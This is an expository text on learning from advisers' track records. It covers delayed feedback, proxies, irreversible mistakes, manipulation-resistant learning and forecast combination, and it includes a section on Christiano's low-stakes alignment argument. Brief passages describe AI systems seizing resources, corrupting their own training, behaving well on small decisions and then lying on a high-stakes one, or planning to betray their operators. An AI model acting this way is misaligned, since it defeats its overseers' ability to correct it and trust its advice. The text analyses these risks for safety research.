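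These limits allow for an opponent who repeats himself. If each adviser has a fixed chance of error and the rounds are independent, a delay does much less harm. Joulani and colleagues found that delay multiplies regret in adversarial problems but only adds to it in random ones. Suppose the errors in the running example are random and independent, and the learner keeps one set of weights and the old learning rate of 0.136. She answers the first 100 questions before seeing any results, and makes about 18 extra errors. After that she learns as fast as she would have without a delay, and finishes with about 136 errors instead of 118.

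At that rate, however, Korotin and colleagues' formula gives a limit above 3,000, so she has no protection against an opponent. The two cautious methods, the 100 copies and the single set of weights with a rate of 0.01, would each make about 260 errors in this example. The faster rate is therefore better for someone who believes her advisers are steady and the questions are unrelated. The cautious methods make sense if one event may decide many answers at once.

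### Varying and unknown delays

In practice some results arrive sooner than others. Joulani and colleagues extend the method of taking turns to this case. The learner gives each question to a copy that isn't waiting for a result, and creates a new copy only when all of them are waiting. The number of copies is one more than the largest number of results outstanding at any time, and it replaces D+1 in the bound. If at most five results are ever outstanding, the limit in the running example is 83.

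The longest delay can be a misleading measure. Hsieh, Iutzeler and colleagues (2020) note in *Multi-Agent Online Optimization with Delays* that if the first result is lost, the longest delay is as long as the whole series, even though only one result is missing.

A single set of weights has the better guarantee when the delays are concentrated in one period. Suppose 100 questions in a row have a delay of 99 and all the others have none. The learner needs 100 copies for that period, so the bound for taking turns is still 339. The sum of the delays is only 9,900, so the bound for one set of weights is about 155.

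Quanrud and Khashabi (2015), in *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays*, explain how she can choose the learning rate without knowing that sum in advance. In each round the sum grows by the number of results still outstanding, which she can count. She lowers the rate each time the running total doubles. Quanrud and Khashabi also prove that two standard methods work unchanged when results are delayed. One adds random noise to each adviser's total loss and follows whoever then has the lowest total. Its regret grows with the square root of the sum of the delays.

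Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026), in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization*, turn a wide class of ordinary learning methods into methods that handle delays. They put decisions and results on one timeline and feed the results to the ordinary method in order of arrival. The regret then has two parts:

- the regret that the ordinary method would have had on the losses in that order, without any delay;
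- the drift, which is the cost of the learner's predictions having moved between a decision and the arrival of its result.

Penalizing the method for changing its predictions limits the drift. The converted method doesn't require the delays or the number of rounds in advance. For convex losses, its regret grows no faster than √T + √S, which is the best possible rate. Earlier methods already reached that rate under full feedback, so the gain there is a simpler proof. For some problems with bandit feedback, the bounds are new.

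They also show that ignoring very late results can help. Ten early questions with a delay of 900 each would add 9,000 to S, and the square root of 9,000 is about 95. Ignoring those ten results adds at most 10 to the loss. Both figures leave out constant factors.

Sometimes the learner's own choices determine the delay. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that either answers a query with a language model or passes it to an expert with limited capacity. The system learns the correct answer only after an expert handles the query. Each query it passes on to learn from also lengthens the queue, so later answers take longer to arrive.

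### Ten-year forecasts

Someone who asks ten advisers for a ten-year forecast every year of a 40-year career gets her first result after ten years and sees about 30 by the time she retires. If one adviser errs 10% of the time and another 30%, with independent errors, 30 forecasts are usually enough to tell them apart. The worse adviser matches or beats the better one's record only about 3% of the time. If the rates are 25% and 30%, the worse adviser finishes with the better record more than a quarter of the time.

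A 40-year career contains four separate decades, so by the block argument she may get only four chances to learn against an opponent. Her guarantee then limits her regret to 0.54 per forecast, which is worse than she could guarantee by tossing a coin. Asking for 100 forecasts a year instead of one doesn't improve the limit, because the delay in rounds grows by the same factor. To bring the limit down to 0.05, she would need about 460 decades.

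More forecasts help if their outcomes are at least partly independent. A recession or a war changes the answers to many questions together, so the outcomes are often only partly independent. By the earlier formula for correlated votes, 100 forecasts due in the same year provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones if their scores have a correlation of 0.1.

The learner also has to store each forecast until its outcome is known. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies learners that can track only a limited number of pending outcomes. A more basic problem for AI advisers is that a new model has no ten-year record, and its provider will probably have replaced it several times before its first ten-year forecasts can be checked.

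She could judge her advisers on short-range forecasts instead, if the same advisers do well at both ranges. Some evidence comes from weather forecasting. Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues (2021), in *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay*, report the average errors of six models over ten years of forecasts for the western United States:

| Model | Precipitation, 3–4 weeks ahead | Precipitation, 5–6 weeks ahead | Temperature, 3–4 weeks ahead | Temperature, 5–6 weeks ahead |
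|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.97 | 22.03 | 2.25 | 2.27 |
| 2 | 22.43 | 22.57 | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| 3 | 22.36 | 22.38 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 21.98 | 22.00 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 21.99 | 21.99 | 2.32 | 2.32 |
| 6 | 23.34 | 23.26 | 2.51 | 2.57 |

For temperature, the six models rank in the same order at both ranges. For precipitation, the three best models change order, but the differences between them are tiny, and the three worst keep their order. Someone who chose a model on its shorter-range record would have picked model 1 for both variables. At the longer range, model 1 was the best for temperature and within 0.2% of the best for precipitation.

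This is encouraging, but the two ranges are only two weeks apart, and predicting ten years ahead may take a different skill from predicting one year ahead. Suppose 40% of present trends will break within ten years, each at a random moment, so 4% break in the first year. Adviser A always predicts that a trend will continue. Adviser B can tell which trends will break within ten years, but not when. Even those trends each have a 90% chance of surviving the first year, so B also predicts that every trend will last the year. Both advisers are right 96% of the time at one year, but at ten years A is right 60% of the time and B is always right.

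We could not tell these two apart from their yes-or-no forecasts for the coming year, however many they made. We could if they gave probabilities, because B would give fragile trends a 10% chance of breaking within the year and other trends no chance. Short-range records are therefore more useful when advisers state probabilities, and when short-range and long-range success depend on the same knowledge.

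### Early proxies

An early proxy is a result that arrives soon and tends to agree with the outcome the learner cares about. The size of a tumour after three months, for example, may be a proxy for survival after five years.

A proxy can be wrong often and still be worth using if its errors are random. Suppose it arrives after 9 rounds instead of 99 and is wrong on 20% of the questions, regardless of what the advisers said. With ten copies of Hedge, the learner's regret measured against the proxy's verdicts is at most 107. As with the mistaken judge in the previous section, random errors shrink every difference between advisers to 60% of its true size. Her true expected regret is therefore at most 107/0.6, or about 179, compared with 339 if she waits for the real outcomes. By this calculation, using the proxy is better than waiting if it is wrong on less than about 34% of the questions.

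As with the judge, the danger is an adviser who predicts the proxy instead of the outcome. Suppose again that the proxy agrees with the outcome 80% of the time. Adviser A predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time and so matches the proxy on 74% of the questions. Adviser B matches the proxy on 95% of them but is right about the outcome only 77% of the time. Scored against the proxy, B is 21 points ahead, although A is 13 points better at predicting the outcome.

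The learner can limit this damage by replacing each proxy score with the real one when it arrives. If the proxy comes at once and the outcome 99 rounds later, she never has more than 99 questions scored by the proxy alone, so B's false lead stops growing at about 21 errors. A's real lead offsets this by about question 260. If she had ignored the proxy, A would have been ahead soon after question 100. If she never replaced the proxy scores, B's lead would keep growing. For someone who makes one decision a year and waits ten years for each outcome, A takes the lead in about year 25, and by then some decisions made on B's advice may be irreversible.

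Flaspohler and colleagues build such replacement into their methods. The learner adds a guess at all the missing losses to the losses she already knows, and drops each guess when the real loss arrives. Good guesses reduce the regret caused by the delay, and even with poor ones her regret grows no faster than √((D+1)T), the best possible rate without guesses.

They tested this on the six weather models, with 26 forecasts a year and two or three results outstanding at any time. By default, they guessed that each missing result would resemble the latest known one. The best of their three methods had a lower average error than any single model on three of the four tasks. A version that rotated among separate copies of the method did slightly worse on all four, with an error of 2.315 compared with 2.303 for temperatures five to six weeks ahead.

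A learner with several possible proxies can treat them as advisers too and learn which to trust. In the weather test, a learned mixture of four ways of guessing avoided the worst results of any one of them, but didn't beat the standard guess overall. But the learner can score a proxy only when the real outcome arrives, so with ten-year forecasts she must wait ten years for the first score.

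## What if a mistake cannot be undone by the time it is discovered?

Learning from a track record means letting advisers make mistakes and then trusting them less, which works only if the learner can absorb those mistakes. A surgeon who removes the wrong kidney may find out the same day, but too late to undo the harm. Hedge's guarantee assumes that no single loss is very large and that today's choice doesn't change what the learner can choose tomorrow. Both assumptions fail in such cases.

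### When one error costs as much as 10,000 others

Suppose a single error in the running example can do as much harm as 10,000 ordinary ones. Hedge's regret limit is proportional to the largest possible loss, so it rises from 34 to about 339,000 ordinary errors, or 339 per question. A learner who caused 33 more catastrophes than her best adviser would still be within the guarantee. She would need about 115 million questions for the limit to fall to one ordinary error per question.

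Hedge also almost stops learning from ordinary errors. It needs losses between 0 and 1, so if a catastrophe counts as 1, an ordinary error counts as 0.0001. At the usual learning rate of 0.136, an adviser who has made 200 fewer ordinary errors than a rival gets less than 0.3% more weight. After 1,000 questions without a catastrophe, the learner would still choose among her ten advisers almost at random.

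She could learn only from ordinary errors, but that record can mislead her. Suppose A makes ordinary errors on 10% of questions and also causes a catastrophe once in 1,000 questions on average, while B makes ordinary errors on 30% and never causes a catastrophe. If a catastrophe is as bad as 10,000 ordinary errors, A does the harm of about 10.1 ordinary errors per question on average, and B does the harm of 0.3. Yet A has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 questions without a catastrophe, and A's record would then show about 200 fewer errors than B's.

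It takes about 3,000 questions without a catastrophe to rule out a catastrophe rate of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, and about 30,000 to rule out 1 in 10,000. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, A would have a higher expected loss than B.

Adding up losses also assumes that good rounds can make up for bad ones. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

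### When a choice changes the options that follow

Ordinary regret ignores how events would have gone if the learner had followed an adviser from the start. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to correct this. Write fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) for the loss in round t after the choices x₁ to xₜ, and X₁, X₂ and so on for the learner's own choices. Then, taking averages over any random choices,

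ordinary regret = Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σₜ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − min_y Σₜ fₜ(y, …, y)

Ordinary regret replaces only the latest choice with y and leaves the earlier ones as they were. Policy regret replaces them all.

The difference can be as large as the whole series. Suppose that whenever a housing manager hires a certain contractor, the next repair fails, whoever does it. If she hires him for all 1,000 jobs, 999 repairs fail. Her ordinary regret is at most 1, because any other contractor would also have failed on those 999 jobs. If she had hired someone else from the start, there might have been no failures. Arora and colleagues observe that a method can achieve low regret by making its competitors look bad.

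No method can guarantee low policy regret if a choice can have permanent effects. For example, a learner might have to choose between two doors, each leading to a room with no exit. In one room she loses nothing in any later round, and in the other she loses 1 in every later round. If she tosses a coin, she can expect to lose about 500 over 1,000 rounds, while someone who knew the right door would lose nothing. Her ordinary regret is zero, because all her options inside either room have the same loss. Full feedback doesn't help, since the loss in the first round is zero whichever door she chooses.

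Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The learner can't ignore an untried option, because it may be the good one, and she can't safely try it. Voters face a similar trap if a candidate would end elections after winning. Arora and colleagues prove that every learner is vulnerable to some trap of this kind, because an opponent who knows her method can make an option she might choose first lead to the bad outcome.

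The problem is manageable if the effects wear off. Suppose the loss in each round depends only on the current choice and the m choices before it. Arora and colleagues then have the learner keep each choice for a block of τ rounds and treat the block's average loss as a single result. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect the previous choice. If R(J) is the method's ordinary regret limit over J rounds, then

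policy regret ≤ τ R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

In one example, a learner chooses among ten contractors using Exp3, the version of Hedge that needs only the results of the learner's own choices, and the effects of each choice last one round. Over a million jobs, the best block length is about 44 and the limit is about 68,000, or 0.068 per job. Over 1,000 jobs, the limit is about 680, or 0.68 per job, which is too high to be useful. The effects of a trap never end, so no block is long enough to outlast them.

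### If no small group of decisions matters much

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers when online learning would be enough to keep an AI system in line. Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions and only its average behaviour over long periods matters. "Long" means much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The argument has four premises:

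1. No single decision can change the eventual outcome by more than a small amount ρ, counting all its later consequences.
2. The operators can retrain the system on its recent decisions within k further decisions.
3. They can score each decision correctly, including its long-term effects.
4. Retraining on these scores works as well as online learning does in theory.

Over T decisions, the system's total shortfall compared with an aligned system, one that acts as its operators intend, therefore grows no faster than ρk√T, so the average shortfall per decision tends to zero. The system may do badly for a while on unfamiliar inputs, but retraining corrects it before much damage accumulates.

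Christiano scores a decision by the outcome expected if the system makes it and then behaves as an aligned system would. A decision that removes good later options therefore gets a low score at once. The shortfalls of the individual decisions add up exactly to the total shortfall, because each decision starts from the position the previous one left.

If ρ is 1, k is 100 and the system makes a million decisions, the bound ρk√T is 100,000, or 0.1 per decision, ignoring constant factors. If one decision can cause a loss of 10,000, the bound is 1,000 per decision. In the two-door example, ρ is about 1,000, so the bound exceeds the most the learner could lose.

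The fourth premise is unproven for modern AI. The √T bound holds for gradient descent, the standard training method, if the loss is convex, but the loss for neural networks isn't. Christiano replies that the system only has to keep up with the best model that training can find, and that any satisfactory approach to alignment must already show that an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. He says the experiments he knows of broadly fit the theory, and he would revise his view if other experiments didn't.

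Correct scores are also hard to get, since the right decision may depend on facts that nobody will know for years. Such delays weaken the guarantee even when losses are bounded. Christiano accepts this and aims only for a system that does as well as an aligned one according to the best available estimates, rather than on every possible sequence of events.

Small decisions can also add up to a disaster. Christiano describes a world full of safeguards in which every large change takes thousands of small steps. People could still lose control there if they didn't understand the steps, because each would get a good score. When stakes are low, people have time to correct a system, but they still need to know what to correct. He thinks the main remaining problem is finding a good way to score decisions.

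He also does not claim that the real world is low-stakes. The assumption rules out AI systems that can quickly seize resources or corrupt their own training, and he treats catastrophes as a separate problem. The stakes also depend on how many copies of a system are running. If 10,000 copies make the same mistake before anyone can retrain them, a loss of 1 per copy adds up to 10,000.

### When some of the feedback is dishonest

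People can corrupt a learning system too, by sending it false feedback. In *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning*, Christiano (2017) studies a service that makes each decision for one of many users, who then reports the loss. A dishonest merchant might pay some users for good reviews. Although the honest users aren't identified, the service should do nearly as well for them as if they had pooled their reports and followed the best adviser for their group.

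Christiano's method builds on specialists, the advisers who speak only in some rounds. Ideally each adviser would stay silent whenever a dishonest user was involved, so that false reports couldn't affect its weight. The method runs a separate learning process for each adviser to learn which users it should speak for. If a user keeps reporting large losses for a good adviser, that adviser learns to stay silent for that user.

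The extra regret is roughly √(kα) per user, where k is now the number of decisions per user and α is the share of dishonest users. If 1% of users are dishonest and each user makes 100 decisions, the extra regret is about 1 per user, or 0.01 per decision, ignoring constant factors. The guarantee holds for every group of users at once, so it also protects a group that merely has unusual tastes.

Knowing who is friends with whom can strengthen the guarantee. It then depends on the share of honest users' friendships that are with dishonest users. This is usually much smaller than the share of dishonest users overall, so the guarantee can be useful even if each user makes only one decision.

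The protection is much weaker if the service sees only the result of the option it chose. Christiano proves that with 1,000 users and ten options, any method can do badly throughout the first 5,000 decisions, even though one option would have caused no losses for some large group of honest users. *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* (Christiano, 2016) describes a related system that helps users decide whom to deal with under very pessimistic assumptions about the other users.

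These results limit the total damage from false reports, but they assume bounded losses, so they don't cover a dishonest user whose first false report causes irreparable harm.

### Asking for help before acting

A learner can avoid traps if someone who already knows the safe action will tell her. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) calls this person a mentor. The mentor might be a human doctor supervising an AI doctor, or a driver ready to take over from a self-driving car. In each round the learner sees the situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows her what to do.

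An action's payoff is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs across all rounds is the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether minus the learner's. The learner never sees the payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues want total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows. Low average regret isn't enough here, because a learner who made 34 extra errors, each with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, would have a 97% chance of causing at least one. They also want the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to approach zero, so that she eventually manages on her own.

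To know when to ask, she must be able to apply an answer to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most a constant L times the distance between x and x′. They call this local generalization. The 2025 paper's example is two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

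This assumption alone isn't enough. Suppose situations are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections, and each section has its own correct action, unrelated to the others. A learner who faces a million random situations and asks 1,000 questions learns about at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. With L = 1, each wrong guess has on average a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and she makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Her chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000, although the mentor would avoid it with certainty. Plaut and colleagues use this construction to prove that any learner who rarely asks will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some problems.

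The task becomes possible if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class of rules that is simple enough for ordinary online learning. Their method has two parts:

- Hedge runs on a list of candidate rules and updates their weights when the learner asks the mentor, which she does at random in some rounds.
- She also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action that Hedge now proposes.

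Hedge limits how often she departs from what the mentor would do, and asking about unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each departure can be. Ignoring constants and logarithms, if a single number describes each situation, she departs at most about 100 times in a million rounds, and each departure has at most about a 0.0001 chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance of catastrophe is then at most about 0.01.

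Describing situations in more detail makes the guarantee much weaker. For a million rounds, the main terms of the bounds are:

| Numbers describing each situation | Added chance of catastrophe | Questions to the mentor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 250,000 |
| 10 | 52% | 720,000 |

The actual bounds are higher, because the table leaves out the same factors. Both quantities improve with more rounds, but very slowly if a situation takes many numbers to describe.

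A learner can easily avoid catastrophe by doing nothing useful, so the 2024 paper left open whether she could also earn high rewards when her actions have permanent effects. Plaut and colleagues proved in 2025 that she can, under similar assumptions. They compared her with a mentor who starts from the same position and makes every decision himself, so a mistake she cannot undo can add to her regret in every later round. If n numbers describe each situation, both her regret and the number of questions she asks the mentor over T rounds grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For n = 10 and a million rounds, this formula gives more than half a million.

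The paper says the method isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect test of whether a situation is unfamiliar, which nobody has, and a mentor who is available whenever the learner asks for help. The guarantee is also relative to the mentor, so a learner with a careless mentor will be careless too. The learner has to trust the mentor before having any record of her own to go on. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if a high-stakes use of AI has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that use altogether.

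### Safeguards that don't depend on learning from failure

A learner can use disagreement among her advisers as a warning. Suppose one of her ten advisers never errs and a mentor can supply the right answer. The learner acts only when all the remaining advisers agree. Otherwise, she asks the mentor and dismisses every adviser who was wrong. She dismisses at least one each time she asks, so she asks at most nine times and never makes a mistake. But with a million advisers, she might have to ask 999,999 times, while the halving algorithm, which follows the majority of the remaining advisers, would make at most 19 mistakes.

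This kind of caution requires at least one adviser who is right when the others are wrong. Ten copies of one AI model would never disagree, so she would never ask. Bayesian versions, in which the learner weighs several possible descriptions of the world and asks for help when unsure, have a similar weakness. According to Plaut and colleagues, they need at least one of those descriptions to be true or nearly true, and they can take too much computation.

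Trials are another option if the learner can reverse their effects. A pilot project or a simulation lets her see an adviser fail with little harm, provided that the trial resembles the real task. Plaut and colleagues doubt that this is enough for general AI systems, which will meet situations in use that no laboratory test included. The learner also needs to know which steps are reversible. One method in the 2024 paper infers this from the order of events. If one situation always comes before another, the step from the first to the second is probably irreversible. This method has no formal guarantee on regret.

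She can also limit what she delegates. If she can tolerate a regret equal to 340 ordinary errors over 1,000 questions, she can let Hedge handle decisions where a mistake does at most 10 times the harm of an ordinary error and leave larger ones to someone else. Raising that limit just because an adviser has done well so far is risky. A dishonest adviser could give good advice on 1,000 small decisions and lie on the first one where a mistake does 10,000 times the harm of an ordinary error. Hedge would reduce the adviser's weight only after the loss.

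When she can make a decision only once, she needs evidence about the advice itself. She can check a mathematical proof step by step without knowing its author's record, and an engineer can check the calculations for a bridge before anyone builds it. This works only if someone can judge the reasoning and the stated reasons are enough to support the conclusion. Inspecting an AI system's internal workings might reveal a danger that is hidden in its answers. Christiano expects that "knowing what the model knows" will be important for catching treacherous behaviour, since a system that plans to betray its operators in some sense already knows about the problem.

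## Do learned weights beat equal weights in practice?

Economists have combined forecasts with learned weights since 1969, but a plain average has often done better. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004, according to *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015). *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that in their comparison, combinations did well against single models, but the best weighting schemes often adapted little or not at all to the data. Consensus Economics, a company that sells combined forecasts, uses a plain average.

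The puzzle doesn't contradict Hedge's guarantee, which is only that Hedge will do nearly as well as the best single adviser. An equal-weight average can do better than that adviser.

### How estimation error cancels the gain

Suppose two forecasters predict economic growth every quarter, and the learner scores them by squared error. Unforeseeable shocks add 1 to each forecaster's average squared error. Independent mistakes add another 0.8 for forecaster A and 1.2 for forecaster B. The best weights are 60% for A and 40% for B, but the learner has to estimate them from the track record.

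| Weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Equal | 1.500 |
| Best possible | 1.480 |
| Estimated from 40 quarters | 1.517 |

The last figure uses a formula from Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*. In favourable conditions, estimating weights for m forecasters from T rounds raises the squared error by a fraction (m−1)/T. With two forecasters and 40 quarters, the increase is 2.5%, while the best weights would reduce the error by only 1.3%. The learner needs about 74 quarters, or more than 18 years, before the gain from better weights offsets the error from estimating them.

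If the forecasters' own mistakes add 0.4 and 1.6 instead, the best weights cut the error from 1.5 to 1.32, and learned weights beat equal weights after about eight quarters. Learning is harder with more forecasters, because each one adds a weight to estimate. With ten forecasters and 40 quarters, estimating the weights raises the error by 22.5%.

*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, notes that estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the best weights are little better than equal weights. Elliott and Liao checked this with forecasts of US economic growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2019. The forecasters made errors of similar size, and their errors tended to go in the same direction. In simulated pools of forecasters like these, the best weights usually improved on the simple average by less than 5%. With seven forecasters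 and 100 rounds, estimating the weights loses 6%, which is more than the best weights gained in nearly all of the simulated pools. With 200 rounds the loss is 3%, still more than the gain in 90% of the pools.

The real forecasts gave a similar result. Elliott and Liao formed 6,648 groups of three forecasters whose forecasts overlapped for more than 40 quarters. On new data, the plain average beat the estimated weights in about half of the groups.

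Averaging does badly when many advisers repeat one another. In another simulation, eight forecasters were equally accurate on their own, but some added nothing to the average of the others. The learner had 100 past rounds and could use equal weights, estimate all the weights, or look for the subset whose average had done best so far:

| Redundant forecasters out of eight | Error with equal weights | Error with estimated weights | Error with the best past subset |
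|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.156 | 1.230 | 1.214 |
| 3 | 1.304 | 1.293 | 1.263 |
| 6 | 1.735 | 1.614 | 1.530 |

Choosing whom to drop takes less information than giving everyone an exact weight. It is worth doing here only when several forecasters are redundant.

Estimated weights can also do worse when the forecasters' relative skill changes, because the weights that would have been best on average in the past may not suit the next forecast. *The forecast combination puzzle* (2016) adds that estimated weights can bias the combined forecast even when every individual forecast is unbiased.

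Some of the puzzle may also come from weak tests. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) points out that two combinations of the same models share all the random variation in those models, which can easily hide the effect of different weights. A test that finds no improvement therefore doesn't prove that the weights were useless.

### Hedge on US economic growth

*From Many Models, One* tested Hedge and related methods on 48 quarters of US economic growth. Each pool contained 1,000 versions of a small neural network with randomly drawn internal connections. Some pools used the same settings for every model, while others varied them. The paper compared simple averaging with three other methods: Hedge with a fixed learning rate; AdaHedge, which sets its learning rate from the record; and "follow the leader", which uses whichever model has the lowest total error so far.

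AdaHedge beat the simple average in all 16 pools, with squared errors between 19% and 42% lower. Follow the leader won in 14 pools and lost in two. The table gives the results for one type of network, where an error of 1 means doing as well as always predicting the historical average:

| Pool | Simple average | Fixed-rate Hedge | AdaHedge | Follow the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same settings | 0.730 | 0.688 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
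| Varied settings | 0.832 | 0.630 | 0.484 | 0.465 |

Varying the models' settings made the simple average worse and the learned combinations better. The variation produced some better models, but about a fifth of the models in the pool had a setting that kept their forecasts close to zero. The simple average gave those models about a fifth of the weight throughout, while AdaHedge could reduce their weight.

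A record of 48 quarters is far too short to estimate 1,000 separate weights by regression. Hedge needs much less data because it compares only the models' total losses, without estimating how their errors offset one another. Its regret bound therefore rises slowly as the pool grows.

The result is less general than the 16 wins make it seem, because every pool forecast the same 48 quarters. In the paper's simulations, learning beat simple methods by a large margin when the pool contained the ideal model, especially if most of the other models used little of the available information. The differences were generally smaller without the ideal model.

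### Testing advisers on questions with known answers

A learner who can't wait for a record to build up can give her advisers a test. Roger Cooke described his method for this in a 1991 book. In the original version, experts answer "seed questions" by giving ranges for quantities whose true values the organiser already knows. An expert gets a high weight if the ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as they should. The organiser then uses these weights to combine the experts' answers to the questions that matter.

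*Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) adapts the idea to language models answering multiple-choice questions. Each model gives a probability to every option. Its score s is the average, over the seed questions, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer, and its weight is proportional to e^s. A model that typically gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 gets twice the weight of one that typically gives it 0.4.

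Because s is an average, the ratio stays near two whether there are 10 seed questions or 1,000. With total log loss, as in the Bayesian form of Hedge, the ratio would double with every question. Averaging therefore leaves several models with meaningful weight. The averaged score also penalizes a confident error more than a hesitant one, unlike a count of right answers.

Zheng and Zhang used about a fifth of the questions in each subject as seeds and tested the weights on the rest. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU knowledge questions. The table gives the percentage of right answers:

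| Pool and questions | Single model for comparison | Majority vote | Equal average | Cooke-style weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three strong models, MMLU | 93.8 | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Three strong models, MMLU-Pro | 87.8 | 87.0 | 86.0 | 88.0 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU | 93.5 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 94.3 |
| Seven mixed models, MMLU-Pro | 88.0 | 84.2 | 83.8 | 87.8 |

With three strong models, the choice of method made little difference on MMLU. With seven models of mixed quality, learned weights beat equal weights by 2.2 points on MMLU and 4.0 on MMLU-Pro, but on the harder questions they only matched the best single model.

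The gains were largest when Zheng and Zhang deliberately added bad advisers. In one test, they combined three real models with five artificial advisers who were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, the equal average was right 67.4% of the time and the majority vote 71.6%. Giving each adviser one overall weight raised accuracy to 84.7%, and using a separate weight for each subject raised it to 88.9%. Real advisers are seldom so consistently wrong about one subject, and it would take more seed questions to detect a weakness that affects only some economics questions.

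Separate weights for each subject also need more data. In the mixed pool on MMLU-Pro, subject weights were less accurate than overall weights with five seed questions per subject (85.9% vs. 86.5%), but more accurate with 50 (87.4% vs. 86.8%).

### People and AI systems in one pool

Forecasting tournaments provide long records of many people answering the same questions. In the tournament that the US research agency IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015, the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, gave more weight to forecasters with better records. It also favoured recent forecasts and pushed the combined probabilities towards 0 or 1, so we can't tell from its victory alone how much the weights contributed.

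AI forecasters can do well without learned weights. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) describes an experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues in which the median forecast of 12 language models was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people. The test had only 31 questions, too few to rule out a modest difference.

The best weights can depend on how much forecasters' predictions differ as well as on how accurate each forecaster is. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combinations of language models on yes-or-no forecasting questions. Many of the leading models made nearly the same predictions, so adding another of them helped little. Grok 4 contributed disproportionately because its predictions were less similar to the others'. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) reports that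 learned combinations can beat every member of a pool by using the pattern of disagreement among the members.

People and language models may complement each other for the same reason. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined 40,762 diagnoses by physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Each adviser ranked possible diagnoses. A diagnosis received the adviser's full weight if ranked first, half if ranked second, a third if ranked third, and so on. The researchers learned the weights from a fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

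They gave each language model its own weight but gave all physicians the same one. Physicians had contributed about 11 diagnoses each on average, and many only one or a few, so individual weights would have mostly reflected luck. A shared weight ignores which physicians are better, but it lets the learner use thousands of answers to decide how much to trust physicians as a group.

Mixed groups were more accurate than physicians alone or models alone. Adding one physician to a model improved accuracy for all five models, although four of them were better than the average physician. When a model failed to list the right diagnosis, an individual physician listed it 30% to 38% of the time. Zöller and colleagues attribute the gain to physicians and models making different errors rather than to the weights.

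*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) compared how people and 20 language models ranked new ventures with how the ventures turned out. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better alone than every simple pool, including the three best models together and all the evaluators combined. Adding the best human's rankings to Gemini's also made them less accurate. A learner with a long record of each evaluator's accuracy might have learned to rely on Gemini, but the paper identified the best model only after the outcomes were known.

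### Five advisers and 60 checked answers

Suppose a learner has checked five advisers' answers to the same 60 yes-or-no questions. The advisers' errors are independent, and both answers are equally likely beforehand, so she can use log-odds weights.

| Adviser | Right answers | Plausible range of true accuracy (95%) | Share of weight from the raw record | Share after allowing for luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
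| A | 48 (80%) | 68–88% | 32% | 25% |
| B | 45 (75%) | 63–84% | 25% | 22% |
| C | 42 (70%) | 57–80% | 19% | 20% |
| D | 39 (65%) | 52–76% | 14% | 17% |
| E | 36 (60%) | 47–71% | 9% | 15% |

Some of the gap between A's and E's scores is probably luck, though taken at face value it would justify giving A more than three times E's weight. Their ranges overlap, and if all five advisers were really right 70% of the time, scores this spread out would still occur about 13% of the time.

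She can estimate how much of the spread is luck by comparing variances. The five scores have a variance of 22.5. If every adviser had the same 70% chance of being right each time, chance alone would produce a variance of 60 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 12.6. Luck would therefore account for about 56% of the variance, and the other 44% suggests real differences in skill. A sensible estimate keeps only 44% of each adviser's distance from the average of 70%. A's estimated accuracy falls from 80% to 74.4%, and E's rises from 60% to 65.6%. The last column of the table uses these estimates.

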